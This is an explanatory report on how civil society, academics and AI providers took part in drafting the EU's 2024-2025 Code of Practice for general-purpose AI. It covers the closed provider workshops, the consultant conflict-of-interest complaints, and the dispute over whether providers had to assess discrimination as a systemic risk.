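# Civil society and academics in the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

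## How the Code was drafted and who took part

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and sets out how AI companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises such models, appointed them and organised the drafting. Nearly a thousand companies, associations, campaign groups and individual researchers registered to comment, most of them from outside the firms that build the models.

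### The law behind the Code

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-Up* of the Code, issued in July 2024, described two tiers of duty. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every provider (a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market) must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also inform companies that build products on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

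Article 55 adds a second tier of obligations for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm linked to the most capable models. A model is presumed to fall into this tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its provider must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Code is meant to answer questions that the Act's brief articles leave open, such as how much testing is enough and what a copyright policy must contain.

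Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A company can also sign only part of the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter only, so xAI has to show its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

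Adherence to the Code also "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the preamble of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs kept this warning in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and it remains in the final text, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu. A harmonised European standard, once one exists, should carry more weight, because compliance with it brings a legal presumption of conformity.

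Article 56 governs who takes part in drafting such a code, and on a close reading it gives nobody a right to be involved. Under paragraph 3, in the version at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the AI Office "may invite" all providers and the relevant national authorities to participate in the drafting, while civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 116* page is even looser, saying that the AI Office "could, where appropriate" consult them. Providers therefore have a somewhat stronger position on paper, since the law provides for them to participate and for other stakeholders only to support. However, paragraph 4 obliges the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to aim for codes that take due account of the interests of all interested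 parties, "including affected persons".

The article also set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission could impose common rules of its own.

### How outsiders got in

In early July 2024, a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the Commission that it seemed to intend to involve only providers at first in drafting the Code. The group included Brando Benifei, who had helped to draft the Act. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), the MEPs feared that this would let dominant companies define the practices "on their own terms", and they asked for a process that included civil society and academics from the beginning.

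*EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported on 11 July that Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, had replied that participation would be by open call. The call came on 30 July, with a public consultation on the Code's contents. ANSA described the opening as a turning point after the MEPs' letter. The timing fits that description but does not prove that the letter changed the plan. MLex, the news service Bertuzzi writes for, understood on 11 July that the call might go out within a week, so the AI Office may already have been preparing it.

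The call was open to all comers only in a qualified sense, because the AI Office set different entry conditions for different groups:

- Providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Downstream providers and other industry organisations needed the same, plus a legitimate interest.
- Civil society and rightsholders' organisations (rightsholders being the authors, performers, publishers and others who own copyright) needed an actual establishment or physical presence in the EU. They also had to show a legitimate interest and to prove that they represented a wider group. The AI Office encouraged organisations that could not to work through one that did.
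- Academics and other experts needed relevant expertise in at least one of the topics, and no presence in the EU. They took part as individuals and did not speak for their universities.

An American developer could join if it had plans for the European market, but an American campaign group without a European office could join only if it qualified as an expert body. The eligibility rules for academics were broad. Nobody received payment, which was presumably harder for a small charity than for a company with a policy department.

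Applications closed on 25 August. The consultation was due to close on 10 September, but according to Euronews (2024) industry signatories had asked for at least two more weeks. The AI Office evidently gave some extra time, since *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), a response from the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, is timestamped 18 September.

### The plenary and the chairs

The plenary, made up of all registered participants, first met on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) put attendance at nearly 1,000. The meeting was online, like the rest of the plenary's work, and only people who had signed up by the August deadline could attend. Participants chose one or more of four working groups, each with its own chairs.

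| Working group | Subject | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical measures to reduce systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Risk management and governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

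These thirteen, "the chairs" for short, wrote the drafts. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Schaake is a former Dutch MEP with a fellowship at Stanford. Peukert is a professor of copyright law in Frankfurt, and Oliver directs an AI research foundation in Alicante. According to the official biographies, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), nine of the thirteen had a university post or a doctoral place, and none then worked for a model provider. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and both he and Rajkumar had helped to build the UK's AI Safety Institute. Academics therefore commented in the plenary and also, as chairs, decided what to do with the comments.

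The AI Office's selection of the chairs was contentious. A week before the kick-off, three MEPs from different parties, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, put a written question to the Commission about it. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission’s selection of chairs*, noted that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. On the day of the plenary, Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, reported that the MEPs still had no answer. The selection criteria were public. Candidates had to show expertise and the ability to run such a process, declare their interests, and have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. The AI Office looked for a balance of gender and geography. The chairs worked unpaid, with support from three contractors, which Euronews (2025) named as the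 consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS.

### Three drafts in four months

Each round followed roughly the same course. The chairs published a draft and discussed it with the working groups, where participants could speak, ask questions and answer polls. Participants then sent written comments through an online form, and the plenary heard a summary of the discussions. The chairs also met the providers in workshops closed to other participants, and many outsiders complained about this. The chairs reported to member states' representatives and the European Parliament too. The meeting dates below are partly based on the tentative timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

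| Stage | Published | Working-group meetings | Provider workshops | Comments due | Days allowed | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | 30 July 2024 | – | 23 October 2024 | 10 September 2024 (at first) | 42 | 427 |
| Draft one | 14 November 2024 | 18–21 November 2024 | Before draft two | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 354 |
| Draft two | 19 December 2024 | 13–17 January 2025 | Week of 20 January 2025 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 336 |
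| Draft three | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March 2025 | Week of 24 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | – |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |

Participants had two weeks to comment in writing on the first draft, as the call had promised. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the working groups began four days after publication and the plenary met on 22 November, which left six days to finish writing. The chairs were also short of time, and they acknowledged in the draft that they had not been able to work out detailed proposals. They included open questions for participants instead.

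The second round lasted 27 days, but these included Christmas and New Year. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), written comments were due on 15 January, before the governance group met on the 16th and the copyright group on the 17th. Participants therefore had to submit written comments on those parts of the text before they could hear the chairs explain them at the meetings.

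The chairs had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February but published it on 11 March, with 19 days for comments. The European Commission wrote in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society organisations and downstream industry.

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, and the final text appeared 102 days later, 23 days before the rules began to apply. Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* pointed out that the text was more than two months past its legal deadline. There was no fourth draft, so the plenary had no chance to comment in writing on any changes the chairs made after 30 March.

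### Who the thousand were

In early 2025, Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divided the civil society participants into three camps in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. The first is AI-safety groups, which she called effective altruists or long-termists. They want strict measures for the most advanced models because they fear existential risks. The second is traditional rights and consumer organisations, which are more concerned with privacy and fundamental rights in the near term. The third is rightsholders' organisations, which by her account care only about making the copyright provisions strong enough to enforce their rights.

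Caroli put industry at roughly 20 percent of all participants and split it into providers of systemic-risk models, other providers, downstream companies and the open-source community. With one thousand participants, that would be about 200 registrations, only some of which can have come from companies with duties under the Code. She did not say how she arrived at the figure, so it is best treated as an informed estimate.

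Besides campaigners, the other 80 percent included many academics and independent experts, who have no category of their own in her scheme. Some counts also include government representatives and observers. Rightsholders count as civil society here, although many are businesses or represent businesses and have a financial stake in how AI companies use their works.

The familiar figure of "nearly 1,000" participants counts organisations and individuals together. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) reported that the call had attracted almost 1,000 "organisations and individuals worldwide", so a professor and a trade association with hundreds of member companies each counted as one. The European AI Office's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) set similar rules for written comments, with each organisation answering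 through a single point of contact and academics answering in a personal capacity. If many individual experts signed up, the number of organisations was well below 1,000. Shares of participants, such as Caroli's 20 percent, are shares of this combined total.

Later totals are harder to reconcile. By December 2024 the Commission's count of "around 1000 stakeholders" included member-state representatives and observers. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the picture-agency association CEPIC, reprints the AI Office's farewell message of July 2025, in which the office reported more than 1,400 stakeholders and more than 1,600 feedback responses over the three drafts. The first two drafts drew 690 submissions, so unless the third drew over 900, the AI Office must have been counting something else, perhaps separate forms from the same participant.

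The earlier figures give a better idea of how many people did the work. If each participant sent one submission, only about a third of those registered commented in writing on the first draft, and about as many did on the second.

Caroli warned that, with outsiders so clearly in the majority, the process could run "against" industry. She argued that this would leave the Code without legitimacy, because providers could decline to sign it.

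## Whether providers had better access than everyone else

The provider workshops were closed to other participants, and the Commission never hid this. People disagreed about whether the workshops gave the companies an unfair advantage or only a reasonable hearing on rules that only they would have to follow.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025, makes the complaint most fully. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and it investigated the Code with the German group LobbyControl. The two groups drew on leaked lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. The papers mostly show what the companies wanted in the text, and the groups relied largely on civil society participants to learn how the process ran. The report therefore gives one side's account, although the Commission's own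 announcements confirm its central point.

### The closed workshops

The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations to the process, by the two groups' count. A reported list of invitees to the provider workshops included 15 American companies, close to half the total, which implies a little over 30 invitees. Among them were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, newer firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and European companies such as France's Mistral AI. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops. The list does not prove who attended, and the American share may simply reflect where most large developers have their headquarters.

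When it announced the first workshop, the European Commission said the chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, possibly based on the providers' submissions to the opening consultation. Chatham House rules applied, so participants could use what they heard but not attribute it to a speaker. The AI Office would write high-level minutes and share them with the whole plenary.

Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never got those minutes. This is probably the most serious procedural complaint, because the AI Office itself had promised the minutes and they were the outsiders' main way of learning what the companies had argued. However, the complaint rests on unnamed sources. The two groups asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but received no reply before publishing.

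The timing of the meetings also helped the providers. Their first workshop came three weeks before there was a draft, when everyone else had only had the written consultation and the kick-off plenary. In January 2025, according to the planned dates, they met the chairs in the week after written comments on the second draft had closed, so no other participant could answer them in that round. The March workshop came a few days before the deadline for written comments, so others could still respond, but without minutes they would have had to guess what to rebut.

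The schedule included four workshops for providers. Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own, but got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, told the two groups that participants heard at this workshop that only minor changes were still possible. The chairs had already settled some questions by then. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they warned stakeholders not to expect the final version to contain key performance indicators, which would measure whether a company had met a commitment.

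### How everyone else took part

In the working groups and plenaries, participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and others could vote them up. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat, so they reacted to speakers with emojis. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, and the deadline could fall before the document under discussion came out.

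Some of this is normal for an online meeting with hundreds of people. An open microphone would not have worked, and ranking questions by votes is a defensible way to ration time. Voting even favoured outsiders, who had far more votes than the providers, but they needed to coordinate to use that advantage, which was difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked the people up afterwards to see if they were likely allies.

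The short deadlines applied to everyone, including providers, but were harder on organisations where one or two people followed the whole process. When the third draft was late, participants heard nothing from the AI Office until the draft arrived in their inboxes. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about a "rushed procedure". A source at an AI governance non-profit said that big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Nobody seems to have counted the staff, but a company with a large policy department could read a long draft over Christmas more easily than a charity could.

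### The case for separate meetings

The European Commission wrote that providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs in each drafting round because they were "the main addressees of the Code". This reasoning fits Article 56, which gives providers a somewhat stronger position. There is also a practical argument for the workshops, since only the developers know in detail how they test and secure their models, and a company is unlikely to explain in front of its competitors and several hundred other people why a proposed test would fail. Jimmy Farrell of the civil society think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that one could see the arrangement as a compromise in which the Commission had let in civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given the providers direct access.

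In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. By headcount, it was right. Developers made up a little over 30 invitees out of nearly 400 organisations, about one in twelve, and their share was smaller still counting the hundreds of academics and experts who joined as individuals. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry briefing in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly complained that "members of civil society" led the working groups. That is a loose description of the chairs, who were mostly academics, but a company could reasonably feel that nobody from industry was drafting the text.

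Corporate Europe Observatory dismissed Google's complaint as superficial, but the two claims are compatible. Outsiders outnumbered providers, who still had more discussion with the people who wrote the text. Which mattered more depends on how the chairs worked. They never put the drafts to a vote, so participants had to persuade them, and a small-group discussion is generally more effective for that than one submission among 350. Google also made its complaint in a private meeting with the Commission, another channel that a company with a Brussels office can easily use.

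The Commission's public answer to the April investigation was weaker than its original justification. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet quoted the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels". That may be true of the plenary and the comment forms, but it cannot be true of the workshops, which the Commission itself had described as coming on top of the providers' place in the plenary. Regnier denied that the companies had extra access when he could have argued that it was justified.

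No chair appears to have replied publicly to the complaint about access. Their closest response was a plan for additional workshops, which the Commission announced with the third draft. The plan could be an admission that the plenary format had not been enough, though the chairs are not on record as saying so.

### Whether the Code needed the companies' consent

The quarrel about meetings was also about what would make the Code legitimate. The best reason for giving providers extra time is Laura Caroli's argument that they could decline to sign a text written against them. Some critics of the process accepted its premise. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign, and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get the signatures.

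Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that once officials treat signatures as the measure of success, any company can dilute the text by threatening not to sign. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. A provider gains little by staying out, since showing that its own measures are equally effective takes more work than following the Code. The Commission could also adopt the Code without the companies, possibly in a stricter form, and make it the official benchmark for everyone. In their view, the Code drew its legitimacy from its thousand participants, and the Commission would lose their trust if it let a few firms overrule them.

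Kroet likewise noted that the Commission could formalise the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure under the AI Act. But a provider that did not sign could argue for its own methods, and the AI Office would have to judge each such provider's methods separately. The companies' consent was therefore valuable to the Commission, though less than they implied. How much less depended on whether officials would use their other powers. In February 2025 Virkkunen had promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", which gave no sign that she was preparing to impose a stricter one.

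### Leaving or staying

Outsiders could not make a comparable threat, because a campaign group that walked out would cost the AI Office a participant and some credibility, but not a signature. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, still withdrew on 2 April 2025. It had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and language models that steadily produce false information, and it was not satisfied with the third draft.

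Written comments had closed three days before the organisation left, so it gave up little formal input and mainly withdrew its name from the process. Those who stayed worried about lending theirs. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that by continuing to engage they allowed the drafters to "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might fall further if they were absent. Others also feared that walking out would only weaken the text.

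Whether it made sense to stay or leave depended on how much the chairs could still change. Staying mostly made the text look more respectable if it was more or less final, but leaving helped the companies if the chairs were still choosing between wordings. Participants had little way to tell which was true, because the chairs were by then working on the final version in private.

### The closed final phase

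After comments on the third draft closed, the plenary saw no further text until publication. Nemitz and Oueslati reported on 30 June that, during this period, a small number of leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Editing without further consultation would have been unremarkable if it had applied equally to everyone.

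This charge is more serious than the one about the workshops. The AI Office had announced and scheduled the workshops in advance and promised minutes. The published procedure did not provide for a private preview of the final text, which would have let a few companies press for changes that nobody else knew about. Nemitz is a plausible source because he spent years in the Commission. But the two authors made the charge in an opinion article, did not name any company as having seen the text and produced no document, so it remains an allegation. Regnier's denial came about two months earlier and does not cover this charge.

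There is some independent evidence that the text changed late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 9 July, a day before the Code was published, that members of the European Parliament from several parties had put written questions to the Commission, protesting against the "last-minute removal" of public transparency measures and a weakening of the provisions on assessing and reducing risk. The MEPs evidently knew what was in the final version before the public did, so by then the companies were not the only outsiders with information about it. The MEPs thought the text had changed substantially since the last public draft, but their protest does not show who asked for the changes. Some could have come from the chairs' own reading of the comments or from the Commission's lawyers.

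### The consultants

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the contractors who helped the AI Office run the process. MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* had described their job as managing the drafting. Insiders described a more modest role to Corporate Europe Observatory: dealing with stakeholders, handling external communications and preparing meetings by collecting questions and input. The contractors also reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. Their summaries could affect which arguments the chairs noticed, because the chairs had only a few weeks per round and could hardly study every submission closely.

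All three contractors had links to companies that the Code would cover:

- Wavestone, the French consultancy that led the consortium, announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot. It won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was already working on the Code. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
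- Intellera, an Italian consultancy, had belonged to Accenture since April 2024. Accenture described itself as a key partner to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can give input on its research priorities.

According to an earlier report, Wavestone had no general-purpose model providers as clients. This may be literally correct, since a firm can earn money installing Microsoft's products without Microsoft being its client. Such a firm would still have a commercial reason to want those products to sell.

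The campaigners asked Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, for his opinion, and he was more cautious than they were. He told them that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that ties do not "necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict of interest. He thought that these ties could compromise the contractors, and that the arrangement might be politically or democratically problematic without being illegal. He thought it mattered whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them knowingly or checked for itself. The Commission had asked bidders to disclose any conflict, so its files should contain the answer. Wavestone declined to say what work it had done, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond. The two groups documented a risk of bias but did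 not produce an example of a slanted summary.

They took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported their complaint that the Commission had not answered follow-up questions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025), they planned to file on 4 June 2025 and argued that the Commission should have rejected the contract, because its own tender terms excluded firms with conflicting interests that might affect their work. The arguments Kroet described concerned Wavestone and Intellera, not CEPS.

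They could point to precedents. In 2020 the previous Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, examined a contract with the asset manager BlackRock for a study on environmental and social factors in bank supervision. She concluded, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*, that the Commission had not checked carefully enough for a conflict of interest. In a case closed three years later (European Ombudsman, 2023), the Commission had hired a competition consultancy to study EU merger policy. It ended the contract during the inquiry, more than six months after the complaint, because people might see the result as biased. The Code appeared 36 days after the planned filing date, so even a quick inquiry would probably have come too late to affect it.

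Eighteen months later, no outcome appears to have been published. The complaint does not appear in the sections on integrity standards or contracts in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*. In spring 2026 Anjinho listed three open inquiries about AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None concerned the consultants, though one concerned the content of a related code of practice and possible gaps between it and the AI Act, including on reporting energy use. She may have dismissed the complaint or closed it without an inquiry. In 2025 her office handled 3,490 new complaints and opened 492 inquiries.

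### Later codes and standards

The AI Office has since organised a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. According to the European Parliament, the office set up two working groups with experts to develop this code, so the basic method was the same. It is unclear whether providers again had separate meetings, and the Commission does not seem to have announced changes to its procedure in response to the complaints about the first code.

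The general-purpose Code is due for review at least every two years, which means by the summer of 2027. The European Commission has said that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process. That might spare small organisations another winter of rushed drafts or leave them with fewer chances to comment. The Commission has not said which steps it would cut.

The same argument is now being made about the technical standards that should eventually carry more legal weight than the Code. A civil society organisation complained to the Ombudsman that the two European bodies drafting them, CEN and CENELEC, need not disclose who works on the texts and do not publish minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman,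 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

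## Whether risks to fundamental rights had to be assessed

The AI Act contains no fixed list of the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce. The chairs had to write one, and they changed it in every draft. Most of the argument was about fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and protection from discrimination.

Large-scale illegal discrimination is the easiest of these to follow from draft to draft. Suppose a model tends to rate job applicants lower when their writing suggests a particular ethnic background. If one employer uses it, only that employer's applicants are harmed, but if hundreds of firms build recruitment software on it, applicants all over Europe face the same bias, and most will never find out why they got no interview. The dispute was about whether the model's developer had to look for this problem or could leave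 it to the firms that build and use the software.

### The list in four texts

The table gives the chairs' own labels in quotation marks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon.

| Text | Risks every provider had to assess | Other risks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft one, November 2024 | "Types of systemic risks": cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Further risks that signatories "may identify" | Compulsory |
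| Draft two, December 2024 | "Selected Systemic Risks": cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | "Additional risks for consideration" | Compulsory |
| Draft three, March 2025 | "Selected types of systemic risk": cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks" | Optional |
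| Final text, July 2025 | "Specified systemic risks": the same four | "Types of risks", which providers must work through to find further systemic risks | Must be considered, but may turn out not to be systemic |

The first draft published by the European Commission had a single list of six risks, to which signatories could add others. The chairs asked participants which risks to add, and how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. CDT (2024), the European office of the digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over rights risks for which there was evidence.

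The chairs' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) introduced the two tiers. It put privacy, surveillance and sexual abuse imagery on the optional list. It kept large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, with a longer description that covered automated decisions about large numbers of people and products that inherit a model's illegal patterns. The chairs left out deliberate misuse. The status of the optional list was a little unclear, because signatories "commit to considering" it in one section and are "invited" to draw from it in another.

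Assessing large-scale discrimination became optional only in the third draft. The second draft listed discrimination among five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, mistakenly wrote that the second draft had already made this assessment optional.

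In that draft, "risk to non-discrimination" is one example on an optional list that also includes privacy, major accidents, critical infrastructure and the stability of the financial system. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, an article in Tech Policy Press, called this list "shockingly broad". Some companies disliked the compulsory list of four risks too. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, complained about the selection in its comments, titled *EU AI Act*, and noted that it had raised concerns since the first draft.

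The third draft required a provider to add a risk from the second list if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. But the provider made both judgements itself, and the chairs described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The third draft also required providers to define in advance what level of risk they would consider unacceptable only for the four selected risks, whereas the second draft had required this for every risk a provider identified.

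### What makes a risk systemic

The chairs based the change on Article 3(65) of the Act, which defines systemic risk. The definition has three parts:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
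3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and users that depend on the model.

The chairs treated the first part as decisive. They explained in the third draft that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. On this reading, expert help with a biological weapon qualifies if only the most advanced models can give it, but biased judgements about job applicants do not qualify, because much weaker models also make them.

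The chairs responsible for the safety chapter still held this view in July. In the statement they published with the final *Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that the "core component" of the definition was specificity to the most advanced capabilities. They asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the obligations only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their main concern in making this request was the number of companies covered. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they expected the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations to cover hundreds of models within a few years.

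Eight people who had negotiated the Act disagreed. In a letter to Henna Virkkunen, which became public on 25 March 2025, they wrote that voluntary assessment of risks to rights and democracy "was never the intention" of the deal between Parliament and Council. Five were sitting MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the Parliament, and two were former MEPs. The eighth was Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states' governments during Spain's presidency of the Council.

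The negotiators thought the chairs had confused two legal questions. The first is whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier, where capabilities matter, although the Commission can also designate a model because of its impact. The second is what the provider of such a model must then assess. They argued that the provider must assess all the harms named in Article 3(65), including those to fundamental rights, with no further test of whether each one comes from advanced capabilities.

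CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes a similar argument in more detail. It objects that a provider had to pass the threshold for the systemic-risk tier and then apply a second capability test to each risk. It also notes that providers must report serious incidents, including infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so under the third draft a company might have to report a harm whose risk it was never required to assess.

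The wording of Article 3(65), taken alone, supports the chairs' position better than the negotiators'. The condition about high-impact capabilities is part of the definition of systemic risk, and the negotiators' letter does not quote it. Although the negotiators know what they meant to agree, a court would start from the enacted text.

The rest of the Act gives the chairs less support. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory text, includes "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" among its examples of systemic risks. A recital cannot override an article, but it is good evidence of what an unclear article can cover, and the phrase "specific to" is unclear. It could mean that the risk exists only at the frontier or, more loosely, that it is linked to what advanced models can do, for instance because firms trust a more capable model with more decisions.

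Article 51 also weakens the case for the strict reading, because it allows the Commission to put a model in the top tier for having an *impact* equivalent to that of the most capable models. If only risks unique to frontier capabilities counted, the provider of such a model might have almost nothing to assess, and the designation would serve little purpose.

The chairs' second draft is perhaps the evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim that the Act left them no choice. It listed the considerations they had used to choose the selected risks, the first of which was that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination was on the resulting list. The Act's definition stayed the same between December and March, so the chairs had changed their minds about how to apply it, as they were entitled to do.

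CDT also tried to argue its case by the chairs' own criteria. It cited research on prejudice against African-American English, which found that larger models can understand the dialect better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a useful counterexample to the idea that bias is a defect of weak models that will disappear as models improve. It does not fully satisfy the strict test, because smaller models may still have the same prejudice to a lesser degree.

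The Act does not make discrimination a systemic risk of every advanced model, but providers have no good reason under it to skip assessing whether discrimination is a systemic risk of theirs. The third draft could not legally have changed this, and its preamble stated that a gap in the Code did not release providers from their duty to assess systemic risks. In practice, though, a company that had assessed the risks on the Code's compulsory list would probably not have assessed any others.

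### Models and finished products

Second, the chairs argued that other rules dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. They named the AI Act's chapters on AI systems (the finished products built on models), the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They emphasised that they considered these risks serious.

The recruitment example partly supports this argument. Whether a biased rating becomes illegal discrimination depends on what the software does with it and how the employer uses the result. The software company can test its product on realistic job applications, while the model's developer may not know that the product exists.

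CDT went through the other laws one by one and found gaps in each:

- **The AI Act's rules for products.** Many products built on a powerful model fall outside the Act's high-risk category, and so escape its main obligations. The maker of a high-risk product must manage risks to rights, but only those that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users adequate technical information. It usually cannot retrain someone else's model. A separate duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights covers public authorities and only some private users.
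- **Data protection law.** Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a given model, and developers have a good deal of freedom in choosing their safeguards.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks to rights applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A developer that runs neither is not covered.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies to designated "gatekeepers", and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

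CDT added that companies building products on the models would also lack information. The draft Code required developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share that documentation with these companies. In the recruitment example, the software company would be solely responsible for finding a bias whose source it could not inspect.

These gaps weaken the claim that model providers need not assess discrimination because other laws cover it, though they do not prove that discrimination meets the definition in Article 3(65). The same argument would also justify removing cyberattacks and chemical weapons from the list, since other laws already forbid them, but nobody suggested doing so.

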